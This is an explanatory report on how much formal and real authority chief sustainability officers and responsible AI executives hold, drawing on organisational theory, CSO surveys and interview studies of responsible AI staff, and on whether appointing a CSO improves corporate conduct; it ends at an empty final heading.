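# Authority and Effects of Chief Sustainability Officers and Responsible AI Executives

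## What are these posts, and what would count as power?

A responsibility executive is a senior person whom a company formally charges with limiting the harm it does. The older kind is the chief sustainability officer (CSO), who is responsible for the company's environmental and social conduct, and the newer is the responsible AI executive, who is responsible for the safety or ethics of its artificial intelligence, whatever the exact title. Some can stop a product or redirect funds, while others hold a symbolic appointment, meaning a post that shows concern to outsiders but does not change decisions.

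The usual starting date for the post is 2004, when the chemical company DuPont made Linda Fisher its chief sustainability officer (CSO). Weinreb Group's *The Chief Sustainability Officer 10 Years Later* (2021), a survey by a firm that recruits sustainability staff, names her as the first CSO at a publicly traded American company. DuPont (2016) claimed more broadly to be the first publicly traded company to name one. Fisher had been deputy administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and she stayed at DuPont for 12 years. The magazine Corporate Knights credits her with notable cuts in pollution and with persuading executives to treat climate change as a source of new products, such as ethanol from plant waste.

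Calling someone the "first" CSO depends on counting by title. Weinreb Group counts only people whose title is exactly "chief sustainability officer", and found 29 of them in 2011 and 95 in 2021. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* reports that 25 S&P 500 companies already had a CSO in 2004, probably because it includes similar titles such as chief environmental officer. Weinreb Group's *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026) lists 193, down from 216 eighteen months earlier, the first decline since the firm began counting.

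Even within DuPont, the CSO title covered different jobs. Fisher told the magazine Site Selection that her role was to give the company strategic direction on sustainability. She was also vice president for safety, health and environment. Krysta Harden, who succeeded her in 2016, came from the US Department of Agriculture and worked from Washington. She ran public policy, government affairs and philanthropy as well as sustainability and product stewardship.

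AI companies created their own versions later. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, OpenAI a head of preparedness, and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety framework (its published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models). Google has senior staff with comparable duties. These posts bear on the decision to release a model, and it is easier to ask who can block it because it is more definite than most sustainability work.

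### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in a policy, charter or job description. Real authority is the ability to change what the company does, with or without that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how a person can have one without the other.

A boss and a subordinate have to choose one project from several, or none, and neither knows at first which projects are good. Each can make an effort to find out. The boss learns the truth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss learns it, she uses her formal authority to pick the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns it, she accepts his proposal, because their interests partly overlap and choosing blind could leave her with something worse. So he gets his way with probability (1 −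 *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide. If *e* is 0.9, he prevails 72 per cent of the time with a busy boss, whose *E* is 0.2, and 18 per cent of the time with an attentive one, whose *E* is 0.8.

The model also explains how hard the subordinate works. If *b* is his private gain from getting his favourite project, he keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*. The more the boss interferes, the smaller that number is and the less the subordinate investigates. Similarly, a safety executive who expects the chief executive to overrule every objection has little reason to look for the next problem.

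In a product launch, however, the head of the product usually both proposes the launch and knows most about it. A chief executive who has no time to investigate therefore gives real authority to the product side, and the safety executive gains influence only by also knowing about the launch.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more urgent a decision is, the less carefully the boss checks it. They mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive, and who then usually have to approve them. A safety executive who sees the test results the night before a launch is in no better position, even if she holds a veto. Subordinates also tell a superior less when their aims differ sharply from hers, because she could use what she learns to overrule them. This suggests that giving a safety executive a veto can make product teams more guarded with her,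 unless she also has a right to see their results.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider could detect real authority by using questionnaires, looking at whom past decisions benefited, finding out who gets courted inside the organisation, and counting how often superiors overrule a person. They warn that the count can be misleading because people stop proposing what they know will fail. If nobody at a company has ever overruled the safety executive, that executive may have real authority or may have given up objecting.

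### Why a company might create a post without power

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, a classic work of sociology, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the offices and programmes that law, the professions and public opinion treat as proper. Doing so brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not the offices work. The paper's examples include safety and pollution programmes.

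When the new office conflicts with the organisation's work, close inspection would put that conflict on record, so managers inspect little, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". This gap between a formal policy or post and daily practice is called decoupling. Nobody has to lie for it to happen, because on their account such organisations run on confidence and good faith among both staff and outsiders, and people save face by overlooking inconsistencies.

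Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to the gap between policy and practice had hidden another gap, which they thought more common and more consequential. A company may carry out its policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's goal, which they call means–ends decoupling. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each gap. A company that adopts a carbon-reduction policy but never builds it into daily work shows the policy–practice gap. Nestlé shows the means–ends gap. It made substantive efforts, including local training, to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, but many years later these efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

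Authority helps with policy–practice decoupling, since an executive with real authority can make a company follow its own rules. It helps much less with means–ends decoupling, because a company may obey a safety executive's every ruling while she relies on tests that miss the harm. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals through 81 interviews and found that the two with the smaller means–ends gap kept finding out what was happening at particular sites and adapted their practices to it. The other two focused on making practices uniform across the company. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, but the finding is a reason to ask what an executive can find out, as well as how much authority she has.

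### Six things to check

These ideas turn into six questions that an outsider can put to any such post.

1. Decision rights. Does the holder advise, approve or veto? Nobody has to act on advice. A required approval means that the decision needs the holder's signature, though someone senior may be able to sign instead. A veto is the right to stop a decision, and it counts as strong only if nobody with an interest in proceeding can override it. INSEAD Knowledge describes the CSO's main job as monitoring, identifying areas of concern and offering suggestions, which puts the typical CSO at the advisory end.
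2. Override. Who can reverse the holder's decision, and what does it cost them to do so?
3. Budget and staff. An executive with no engineers has to rely on tests that the product team ran. Some CSOs, Corporate Knights reports, have no direct reports and little influence, while others run professional departments.
4. Access to information. Which results does the holder see, how early, and does she see them by right or by favour?
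5. Reporting line. Whoever the holder reports to hears an objection first and can soften it before it travels further up.
6. Protection from removal. Who can dismiss the holder, cut her pay or abolish the post, and does that person need anyone else's consent?

A bad answer to one question can cancel good answers to the rest, which is easier to see in a case.

### One objection under four designs

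Suppose a company plans to launch an AI assistant on Thursday. The assistant can operate a customer's computer, and in 3 of 200 test runs it deleted files it was told to keep. The safety executive wants six weeks to fix the fault. The product head and the chief executive want to launch on schedule because a rival's product is due the same month and the quarter's sales forecast depends on the date.

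If the safety executive can only advise, she writes a memo, and no one has to reply to it. The chief executive reads the memo or the product head's summary of it, and the launch goes ahead unless he is persuaded to stop it. If he trusts her and knows nothing about the fault himself, he could well follow her advice, as the uninformed boss in the model follows an informed subordinate. But the product head is also informed and wants to launch, so the chief executive has to decide which expert to believe, knowing that the launch would bring in revenue.

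If the product instead needed her approval, which the chief executive could override, the product head would have a reason to bargain with her before Thursday. He might offer to release the assistant to one customer in a hundred, or to switch off file deletion. Many objections would probably end in compromises like these, which would not appear in a count of vetoes. If she still refused, the chief executive would override her and the product would ship on time, but one named person would be answerable for that decision.

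The company could make it harder to override the executive, say by requiring written reasons and a notice to the board. Aghion and Tirole analyse a boss who loses something by taking back a delegated decision, and so does it only when leaving the decision alone would lose her more. By the same reasoning, the company would let the executive's objections to launching minor products stand but override objections to the products worth most to it, which may also be the ones that could do the most damage.

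If the safety executive has a veto that the chief executive can appeal to the board, the product does not launch on Thursday. The chief executive must first convene the directors and persuade them, which leaves time for repairs. The veto's strength depends on the directors. They do not run the product, but they answer to shareholders who may want it sold, and top executives often dominate boards that formally outrank them. Directors who hear only the chief executive's account will probably side with him. They have a real choice if the safety executive can bring them her own test results. But a chief executive who has the power to dismiss her can avoid the board. If he dismisses her on Friday and appoints a successor who signs on Monday, the veto has delayed the launch by only four days.

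The last of the four designs, and the strongest on paper, gives the person who runs the product a veto that nobody can override or appeal. If her bonus depends on the launch date and an engineer on her staff brings her test results showing three failures in 200, she may weigh the failures against the date and approve the launch. An outsider counting overridden objections would find none.

This arrangement has advantages. The holder knows the product well, and if the failures worry her, she can order six weeks of repairs without asking permission. Ikea has a similar arrangement, in which each country chief executive is also the CSO. The head of the Canadian business told Corporate Knights that the dual role keeps everyone "pulling in the same direction". That is a good reason to combine the jobs when safety and sales don't conflict. But a veto is needed when they do, and its holder then has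 an interest in proceeding, so it is not a strong veto by the test above.

### Better conduct and concessions

A post with power could change the company's conduct, for instance by reducing pollution or making products safer. It could also change how the company responds to outsiders' demands. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, gave the name private politics to conflicts that the parties fight and resolve without relying on law or government. Campaigners press the company directly, often through a boycott. A concession is a change the company makes after campaigners, investors or staff demand it. Receptivity is how likely a company is to concede when challenged. It is hard to observe directly, so McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, infer it from how companies treat shareholders' proposals on social issues. A resistant company asks the US securities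 regulator for permission to leave a proposal off the ballot, while a more open one lets shareholders vote. The most receptive companies settle and the proposers withdraw, as happened at Gillette in 2003 with a proposal on environmental risk.

A company can concede to activists without improving its conduct. Baron's *Going Head to Head* (2003) recounts how Greenpeace activists in 1995 occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell planned to sink at sea. Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30 per cent during the boycott that followed, and the company gave up the plan. This was a concession, but it is less clear that it was better conduct, because the chairman of Shell Germany had cited studies that favoured deep-sea disposal on environmental grounds. He was not a neutral judge, but we can't tell from the size of the boycott whether he was wrong.

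The brewer Anheuser-Busch is the opposite case. In 1982 Jesse Jackson demanded that it place 15 per cent of its deposits, distributorships and purchases with black-owned businesses, to match black customers' share of its sales. The company refused and publicised its existing record, which included $18 million of purchases from minority suppliers. Jackson withdrew his criticism after a meeting in 1983. Anheuser-Busch had conceded nothing, yet it believed its minority programmes were among the best in the country. A responsibility executive could likewise cut emissions that no campaigner had mentioned, or settle a campaign by publishing a report without reducing emissions.

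## What budget, staff and decision rights do responsibility executives have in practice?

Most of the evidence about these posts comes from surveys and interviews with the people who hold them. CSOs readily say whom they report to and how many staff they have, so those two of the six checks are fairly easy to apply. They are rarely asked in surveys whether they have ever stopped a project, or who overruled them when they tried. Three interview studies of responsible AI staff contain few numbers but describe in detail what happens to an objection inside a technology company.

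### How a CSO's authority changes as a company matures

Miller and Serafeim's *Chief Sustainability Officers* (2014) used a survey and interviews to study how a CSO's authority differs between companies that are more and less committed to sustainability. According to Gerdeman's article about the study, *Who Is the Chief Sustainability Officer?* (2014), the 66 respondents came from 27 industries, and some had the CSO title while others had similar duties under another title. Miller and Serafeim described three stages.

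In the Compliance stage, a company does what regulations require, and some employees volunteer for recycling projects. Nobody manages these efforts centrally, and most companies at this stage have no CSO.

In the Efficiency stage, which many companies never move beyond, the company looks for savings from using less energy and water and producing less waste. It is more likely than before to appoint a CSO, who works with the chief executive, makes the business case for each change and leads its execution. Serafeim calls such measures "an easy sell". This stage is therefore a poor test of authority, because a CSO needs little authority when every proposal saves money.

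The few companies that reach the Innovation stage change what they make or how they buy. Gerdeman mentions Nike, which overhauled its supply chain after accusations that subcontractors had violated human rights, and Dow Chemical, which developed components for solar panels. At this stage, the CSO takes over ultimate responsibility for sustainability from the chief executive, but delegates decision rights to departments and business units and holds them accountable for the results. Miller and Serafeim attribute the delegation largely to strategies becoming more specific to each company, which makes them harder to run from one office.

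So the CSO gains authority but makes fewer decisions herself. At an Efficiency company, she might choose which factory gets new boilers. At an Innovation company, the head of purchasing would decide which suppliers to drop, and she would ask him to account for his decision. Her real authority then depends on what she can do if he drops none of them.

Companies may not move from one stage to the next. The study compared different companies at different stages and did not follow the same companies over time. Companies with a strong commitment may have appointed strong CSOs from the start. The study also covered only 66 people in 27 industries, or two or three per industry, and they were describing their own importance.

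A more visible sign of standing is a seat in the top management team, the small group of executives around the chief executive. Strand, a management researcher, reviewed these teams at a thousand large public companies in the United States and Scandinavia. The Scandinavian companies were significantly more likely to have a member whose title included corporate social responsibility or a near synonym. Companies with such a post were three times as likely to appear in the Dow Jones sustainability index, according to Reuters Events' *The impact of boardroom ethics, how multinational supply chains can help*, though Strand did not claim that the post caused this.

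Responsibility managers can also lose their influence over time. Risi and Wickert (2017), in *Reconsidering the ‘Symmetry’ Between Institutionalization and Professionalization*, drew on 85 interviews with corporate social responsibility managers at multinationals, some of whom are called sustainability or ethics officers. As social responsibility became routine in these companies, some of the managers who had promoted it became peripheral. The companies had needed them to start the work, but procurement managers and accountants later took over much of it and gained influence over it. One interviewee welcomed this, saying, "Our mission is fulfilled if we are no longer needed."

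Responsibility managers share their expertise because their job is to get other people to apply it. Other professions guard theirs more closely. Doctors faced with a new hospital computer system, for instance, have found ways to keep control of how their expertise is used. Risi and Wickert suggest that responsibility managers may be able to slow their own decline by widening their expertise, and warn that a company with more such managers does not necessarily have more advanced practices. They also read their findings as support for Strand's argument that a manager's decline may be a sign of success.

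When a responsibility office shrinks, it may mean that its work has spread to other departments or that the company has lost interest, and the organisation chart looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the purchasing department still rejects suppliers over working conditions after the office has shrunk. Even when the work has spread, a procurement manager also has to worry about prices and delivery dates, so a company that relies on him may no longer have anyone whose main job is to object.

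### Reporting lines, staff and money in 2025 and 2026

For its July 2026 report, Weinreb Group surveyed 69 CSOs at companies listed in the United States, 36 per cent of those it had counted. The share who report to the chief executive had fallen to 14 per cent, from 33 per cent in January 2025. A quarter said that their function had moved within the company since January 2025, and a growing share now report to the legal department. The shift to legal had begun earlier. Nearly 20 per cent of CSOs reported to legal in 2025, about double the share two years before, according to Weinreb Group data quoted in Sustainable Brands' *The CSO at an Inflection Point*.

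Weinreb Group suggests that sustainability has matured, so chief executives who set up the function and got it working are now handing it to whichever department can use it best. This resembles what Risi and Wickert found and may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to see why so many programmes would have matured in the same 18 months. A change in the work seems a likelier cause. Nearly 90 per cent of the CSOs in Weinreb Group's *2025 CSO Report* (2025) were spending more time on regulatory compliance than two years earlier. BSR's *The CSO at a Crossroads*, which draws on interviews with 31 CSOs in the summer of 2024, also describes a role that was once entrepreneurial and has become part of corporate governance and compliance.

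Moving a responsibility executive under the general counsel makes sense if compliance takes up most of the job, but it probably affects which objections reach the top of the company. A general counsel, whose main concern is the company's legal exposure, should quickly pass on a warning that a planned announcement would break disclosure rules, but may be less likely to pass on one that a lawful project will do harm.

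The size of the fall is uncertain. It was from roughly 24 of 72 respondents in 2025 to 10 of 69 in 2026, and the two surveys may have covered different people and companies. *Elevating the CSO's Voice*, a survey by Egon Zehnder, another executive search firm, found that half of the CSOs reported directly to the chief executive. Any single figure for CSOs' reporting lines therefore mostly describes the sample it came from.

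Staff numbers have held up better. Weinreb Group found an average team of 20. Since January 2025, 28 per cent of CSOs had seen their team grow and 17 per cent had seen it shrink. Outside their own teams, 42 per cent reported more people working on sustainability and 13 per cent fewer, which is some evidence that the work is spreading and not just disappearing. (The report's introduction turns this into a 42 per cent increase in the number of such people, which the survey did not measure.)

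An average of 20 staff can hide large differences between companies. *Chief Sustainability Officer role faces identity crisis, says Imperial study* (Imperial College Business School, 2023) reports that interviews with 37 sustainability executives, at companies including Unilever and Shell, found wide variation in team size and status. A head count also doesn't show who directs the staff. At the yogurt maker Stonyfield Farm, the vice president of sustainability innovation oversaw 70 people in nine teams, all of whom had other day jobs, according to *Should the Chief Sustainability Officer be Sustained?*, an undated article in Chief Executive magazine. Their ordinary managers presumably set their priorities when time was short.

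In Weinreb Group's 2026 survey, 80 per cent of CSOs said their budget had risen or stayed flat since January 2025, and 20 per cent said it had fallen. The report doesn't give budget amounts. A flat budget can amount to a cut when responsibilities grow, and 42 per cent of the CSOs had taken on wider responsibilities over the same period. One complained of lacking the staff and resources to match.

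Refitting a factory costs far more than employing 20 people, and someone other than the CSO usually controls that money. Sustainable Brands cites a Verdantix finding that at 77 per cent of companies the chief financial officer plays a leading or significant role in funding and shaping sustainability initiatives. A CSO may therefore have a secure budget for reports, travel and staff but still have to ask the CFO to fund anything that would reduce emissions.

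Weinreb Group found that CSOs have been leaving at a steady rate of about 36 per cent, while new appointments have dropped from a norm of about 62 per cent to 24 per cent. Both percentages seem to be shares of the previous list, because subtracting 36 per cent from the 216 CSOs of January 2025 and adding 24 per cent gives 190, close to the actual 193. If so, more than a third left within 18 months, and the average CSO stays for three to four years, which is short for someone whose targets may be a decade away. Weinreb Group did not publish reasons for the departures, so the number of CSOs who were forced out is unknown.

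Companies are now filling fewer of the vacancies and creating fewer new posts. The boom was recent. Eight publicly traded American companies named their first CSO in 2018 and more than 40 did in 2022, according to Gelfand's (2023) article for Stanford's business school. Weinreb Group says that the post grew at a particular cultural and political moment and that the decline may be a correction, though it cautions that one fall is not a trend. Still, Meyer and Rowan's theory of legitimacy would predict that at least some companies would create the post in a favourable climate and leave it vacant in a hostile one.

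A survey of CSOs reaches only people who still have the job, so it leaves out companies that have eliminated the post. As a recruiter, Weinreb Group also has an interest in the post's success, and it interprets several numbers favourably. For instance, it counts as a strength that 88 per cent say their board's engagement has increased or stayed the same, but that figure would include boards that were not engaged in 2025 and still are not.

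### What CSOs can decide

In Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *Driving Sustainability Strategy Home*, 74 per cent of respondents said that sustainability was a core element of their organisation's purpose and strategy, but only 43 per cent said that the role overseeing it had the decision-making authority to execute change. Some of these organisations may let business units make the decisions, as Miller and Serafeim's most advanced companies do, but such companies are too rare to explain much of the gap. PwC's *Empowered Chief Sustainability Officers*, an older review of 1,640 listed companies, found that just under a third had a formal CSO, and that many others had a CSO with a limited mandate or low standing.

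A survey from September and October 2025 had similar results. Sustainable Brands, which runs conferences and networks for sustainability professionals, surveyed 176 of them, including 47 CSOs. Only 25 per cent said the CSO had significant influence over corporate strategy, and 27 per cent said their organisation considered sustainability consistently in all major decisions. The obstacles respondents named most often were a perception that sustainability has little financial impact (74 per cent), short-term pressures (71 per cent) and limited executive support (63 per cent). About half named a lack of resources.

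Companies nevertheless judge their CSOs by results. In the same survey, 69 per cent said that progress towards targets, such as emissions cuts, was a measure of success, and 50 per cent named financial impact. Many CSOs are therefore answerable for outcomes that other executives control. This gives them a reason to favour modest targets and projects that a business unit already wants, because they can deliver those without opposition.

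CSOs describe a job that depends largely on persuasion. When Weinreb Group asked them which qualities they needed most, 55 per cent chose the ability to influence without authority, more than chose any other quality. Kelley, an executive at the trucking company YRC, told Chief Executive magazine that the word "chief" in his title gave him credibility with the people who maintained the trucks. YRC had begun to put drivers up in hotels overnight so that they would not sleep in their cabs with the engine running, and the rooms cost about the same as the diesel saved.

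This is real authority, but the change cost the company almost nothing. If the hotel rooms had cost twice as much as the diesel, Kelley would have needed either his own budget or a chief executive willing to pay. Neither Weinreb Group nor Sustainable Brands reports how often CSOs won that kind of argument, how often they refused to approve something, or who overruled them.

### Responsible AI staff before safety frameworks

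The three interview studies of responsible AI staff are now dated. Their fieldwork ended before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks, and most interviewees worked on fairness and similar problems in ordinary products, not on severe risks from the most capable models. Many were researchers, engineers or programme managers rather than executives. Such staff would work for a responsible AI executive, so how much they had to rely on diplomacy is a clue to how much authority backed them.

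The earliest of these studies, *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), drew on interviews with 17 people and longer observation of the industry, including meetings of "ethics owners". All 17 worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 15 were team leaders or principals with some formal responsibility for ethics. The study mainly found that ethics owners had to answer outside criticism of the industry while working within the beliefs that critics were attacking. Those beliefs were that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market determines what a company can afford to do.

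For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They found that organisations most commonly acted only under pressure from the press or regulators, and left the work to individuals. Fourteen of the 26 worked alone. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers in their spare time, outside their official jobs.

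*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that companies had published principles and hired AI ethics experts, but had not given those experts the authority, money or required reviews that would have changed products, a pattern known as decoupling. The lead author conducted 25 interviews, 21 with people involved in AI ethics and four with machine learning staff who had no such role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

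The most obvious change since then is that AI companies now name the people and committees involved in their written procedures for releasing models. Most of the people interviewed in 2019 and 2022 had no such procedures. The new procedures do not remove the pressures those interviewees described, which came from launch dates, pay and promotion.

### Persuading product teams

Product managers controlled the schedule and the resources, so ethics staff had to persuade them one at a time. Before presenting results, one person interviewed by Ali and colleagues would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person was in the room. Another said she limited her messages to engineers because she needed their help and didn't want to annoy them. If nobody had set aside money for a better dataset or a fairness test, ethics staff sometimes asked the product team to pay for it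 from the project's budget, which let the team under review decide whether to fund the review.

With limited time, ethics staff spent more of it with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the least careful teams may get the least scrutiny. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias several times.

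Teams tended to consult ethics staff when a model was already trained and close to launch. By then, the most useful advice, to change the design, also took the most work to follow. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, and several wanted management to make early review compulsory.

Frequent company reorganisations also broke relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Influence that depends on knowing the right people has to be rebuilt after a change of boss, while a formal right to review products would survive it.

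Outside reviewers also see their recommendations go unimplemented. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said that they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This shows that auditors can find a fault without getting it fixed, but not how often that happens, since one ignored recommendation is enough to place an auditor in the 80 per cent.

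### What companies reward

One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that employees were rewarded for revenue, launches and user engagement, such as clicks. In their meetings, ethics owners repeatedly discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. Rakova and colleagues found the same incentives among responsible AI staff, who most commonly said their employers measured them on revenue-generating work. Volunteers had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into their performance evaluations at all.

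These measures place the burden of proof on the person who objects. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, a former intern at a company that made its money from engagement, had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's systems were not set up to collect it. Without proof of harm, the company left the feature as it was and did not require anyone to show that it was safe.

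Some staff tried to solve this by inventing measures of fairness, which at least gave engineers something to work towards. The engineers then asked what score they needed, 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no good answer. A target score would have made the work easier to reward, but it would also have allowed teams to stop thinking about fairness once they reached it.

Another way to gain influence was to help teams ship products. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. These are good arguments when the harm is also a product defect. A speech recogniser that fails on some accents loses customers, so its product manager should want to know about the problem.

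They are much weaker when a product works as intended but harms people who are not customers, or when the right course is to build nothing. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recalled a case in which the answer was not to use AI for the feature. Someone who has earned her access by being useful has to use up much of her goodwill to say that. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if people think a review is a roadblock that adds no value, they will skip it "because they don't have to".

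Fear of bad publicity gave staff some leverage that the usefulness of their work did not. In interviews with Rakova and colleagues, staff said they asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models nearing release, and their results led the company to create a full-time team.

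### Who bears the risk of objecting

No required procedure included a step for objecting, so people who objected did so on their own initiative. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Another had started the AI ethics work at his company and then left it. He expected that he would one day find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he saw nothing that would protect him. He also thought it unreasonable to put that pressure on people who were often too junior to make the decision.

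Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups tended to carry more of this risk, partly because they were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also reported stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year.

The same risk affects the evidence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. This could bias the findings in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk and those with the most to fear may have stayed away. Some of the researchers also worked in the industry they were studying. One of Ali's co-authors was at Google, and Rakova's team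 included staff of Accenture and Spotify.

Interviews may also miss successful objections. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. A responsible AI team could therefore have stopped several without any outsider knowing. Rakova and colleagues found a few organisations with regular reviews, internal review boards and a route for taking concerns to management, but they could not say how often such boards said no.

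In a workshop at a machine learning conference, 13 groups of four to six people interested in responsible AI each redesigned an imaginary company. Several groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could overrule, available at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members. They reasoned that a company should ask whether a system ought to exist before asking how to make it fair, and must stop the work if the answer is no.

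## Do companies with a chief sustainability officer behave better?

Companies with a CSO tend to have better ratings for social and environmental conduct, but it is much less clear that the CSO is the reason, and two analyses of measured pollution contradict each other. Researchers can learn from interviews how a CSO persuades a colleague, or fails to, but not how the company would have behaved without her. To try to find that out, they have compared companies with and without a CSO and followed companies for several years after an appointment.

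Nearly all of this evidence concerns large American companies, mostly in years when few of them had a CSO. Even in 2014, only 90 S&P 500 companies had one, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article by the management researcher Guoli Chen. CSOs now spend more time on regulatory compliance, so an effect found in 2010 data may be larger or smaller today.

### Ratings of good and bad conduct

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied 442 S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014, using ratings in five areas: community, diversity, employee relations, environment and products. They scored responsible conduct (voluntary action to improve social conditions) separately from irresponsible conduct (action that harms the legitimate long-term claims of an identifiable group). A mining company that pays for a village school and poisons the village's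 river would score on both, whereas a single net score could hide the harm from the pollution.

Companies with a CSO scored 1.342 units higher on responsible conduct and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible conduct. Fu and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a CSO draws the other executives' attention to social issues, and they, like most people, react more strongly to bad news than to good. Chen's example is that a company earns some goodwill for generous sick leave but would face much stronger condemnation for polluting a river.

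Many researchers in this field use ratings from KLD, an agency that MSCI later bought, which lists specific "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. A drop of 3.338 units is hard to interpret as 3.338 fewer concerns, because S&P 500 companies averaged only 2.4 KLD concerns between 2002 and 2008.

Chen describes the measures as standardised, which suggests a different reading, in which a unit is one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores are spread) and the five areas are added together. A fall of 3.338 would then average two-thirds of a standard deviation in each area, enough to move a company from the middle to roughly the best quarter of companies. That is a large change for one appointment to produce, so at least part of the difference probably existed before the CSO arrived.

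The larger effect is on concerns, the more believable side of the ratings. Comparisons of KLD's environmental ratings with companies' actual performance suggest that the concerns are accurate and the strengths much less so. But an agency can list only what it hears about, so a CSO who answers complaints quickly might keep an incident off the list without reducing the harm.

More recent ratings give a similar result. *Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures* (Jasa, Le and Nie, 2025) found that companies with a CSO scored higher on all three components of ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. But if a rating agency gives credit for having a senior person in charge of sustainability, the appointment alone raises the score. The same problem could affect Strand's finding about the Dow Jones sustainability index.

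According to the abstract by Fu and colleagues, a CSO's presence was more strongly related to conduct at companies with a sustainability committee on the board and in "culpable" industries such as tobacco. The results in Chen's article are more mixed. A board committee was associated with a larger reduction in irresponsible conduct, particularly in culpable industries, but with a smaller increase in responsible conduct. The increase in responsible conduct was also no larger in culpable industries than elsewhere.

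Chen suggests that committee directors and CSOs agree about what the company should stop doing, but disagree about what counts as doing good and may compete for money and support. Or companies with a committee may already have been doing most of the usual good works, leaving a CSO less to add. Either way, a board committee seems to help more with preventing harm, the part of the job most like a veto, than with doing good.

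### Companies choose whether to appoint

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that companies choose whether to have a CSO, and those that want one may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their conduct. This selection problem can produce a large difference between the two groups even if CSOs have no effect.

Companies with a CSO can average fewer concerns than companies without one even if CSOs have no effect, because careful companies may be more likely to appoint them. Suppose that half of all large companies are careful and average two concerns each, that the other half are careless and average five, and that a CSO makes no difference to either kind. If 80 per cent of the careful companies and 20 per cent of the careless ones appoint a CSO, companies with one will average 2.6 concerns and companies without one 4.4. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that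 CSOs prevent 1.8 concerns per company.

The comparison can also understate the good that CSOs do. A company may appoint a CSO because regulators have just caught it dumping chemicals. If many companies do this, those with a CSO will look worse than those without, even if every CSO is doing some good.

*Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* offers some direct evidence about why chief executives appoint CSOs. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that chief executives compete with other companies in their industry for the approval of outsiders. When those companies improve their conduct, a chief executive sees a competitive threat and becomes more likely to appoint a CSO. An appointment also becomes more likely when their conduct worsens. The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge a series of invented situations that differ in several respects at once. Appointing a CSO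 in an invented situation has no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence of what chief executives consider than of how often they act on it.

These motives make the selection problem worse, because the same pressure could improve a company's conduct without help from a CSO. A chief executive whose main rival has just cut its emissions might hire a CSO in March and order cleaner equipment in April. A researcher who can see the appointment and the emissions, but not the chief executive's reasons, will credit the CSO with the drop in emissions.

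Companies also choose whether to keep the post. Now that the number of CSOs has fallen, Weinreb Group suggests that companies with a long-term commitment to sustainability are keeping the role while others drop it. If that's right, the average company with a CSO will look better than it did in 2024, even if no CSO has achieved more. Researchers have also found better environmental performance at American companies with a chief digital officer, which may mean that companies that create new executive posts generally differ from those that don't.

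### What the statistical remedies can fix

One common way to reduce the selection problem is to compare each company with itself over time, using a method called fixed effects. This removes any influence that stays the same, such as the company's industry or a long tradition of caution. A new chief executive who wants both a CSO and cleaner factories could still distort the results, because that influence changes along with the appointment.

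Matching pairs each company that has a CSO with a similar company that doesn't. Jasa and colleagues checked their result with matching and with entropy balancing, which gives some comparison companies more weight so that the two groups have similar characteristics overall. Both methods can only adjust for characteristics that have been measured, such as a company's size, profits and industry, and not for how much its chief executive cares about pollution.

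To deal with unmeasured motives, a researcher needs an instrument: something that makes a company more likely to appoint a CSO but has no other effect on its conduct. Good instruments are rare. Wang and colleagues' results show that the conduct of other companies in the industry affects who appoints a CSO, but it isn't a valid instrument because it also affects a company's conduct directly. A rival's cleaner factories put pressure on a company to clean up its own, whether or not it appoints a CSO.

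### What happened after the appointment

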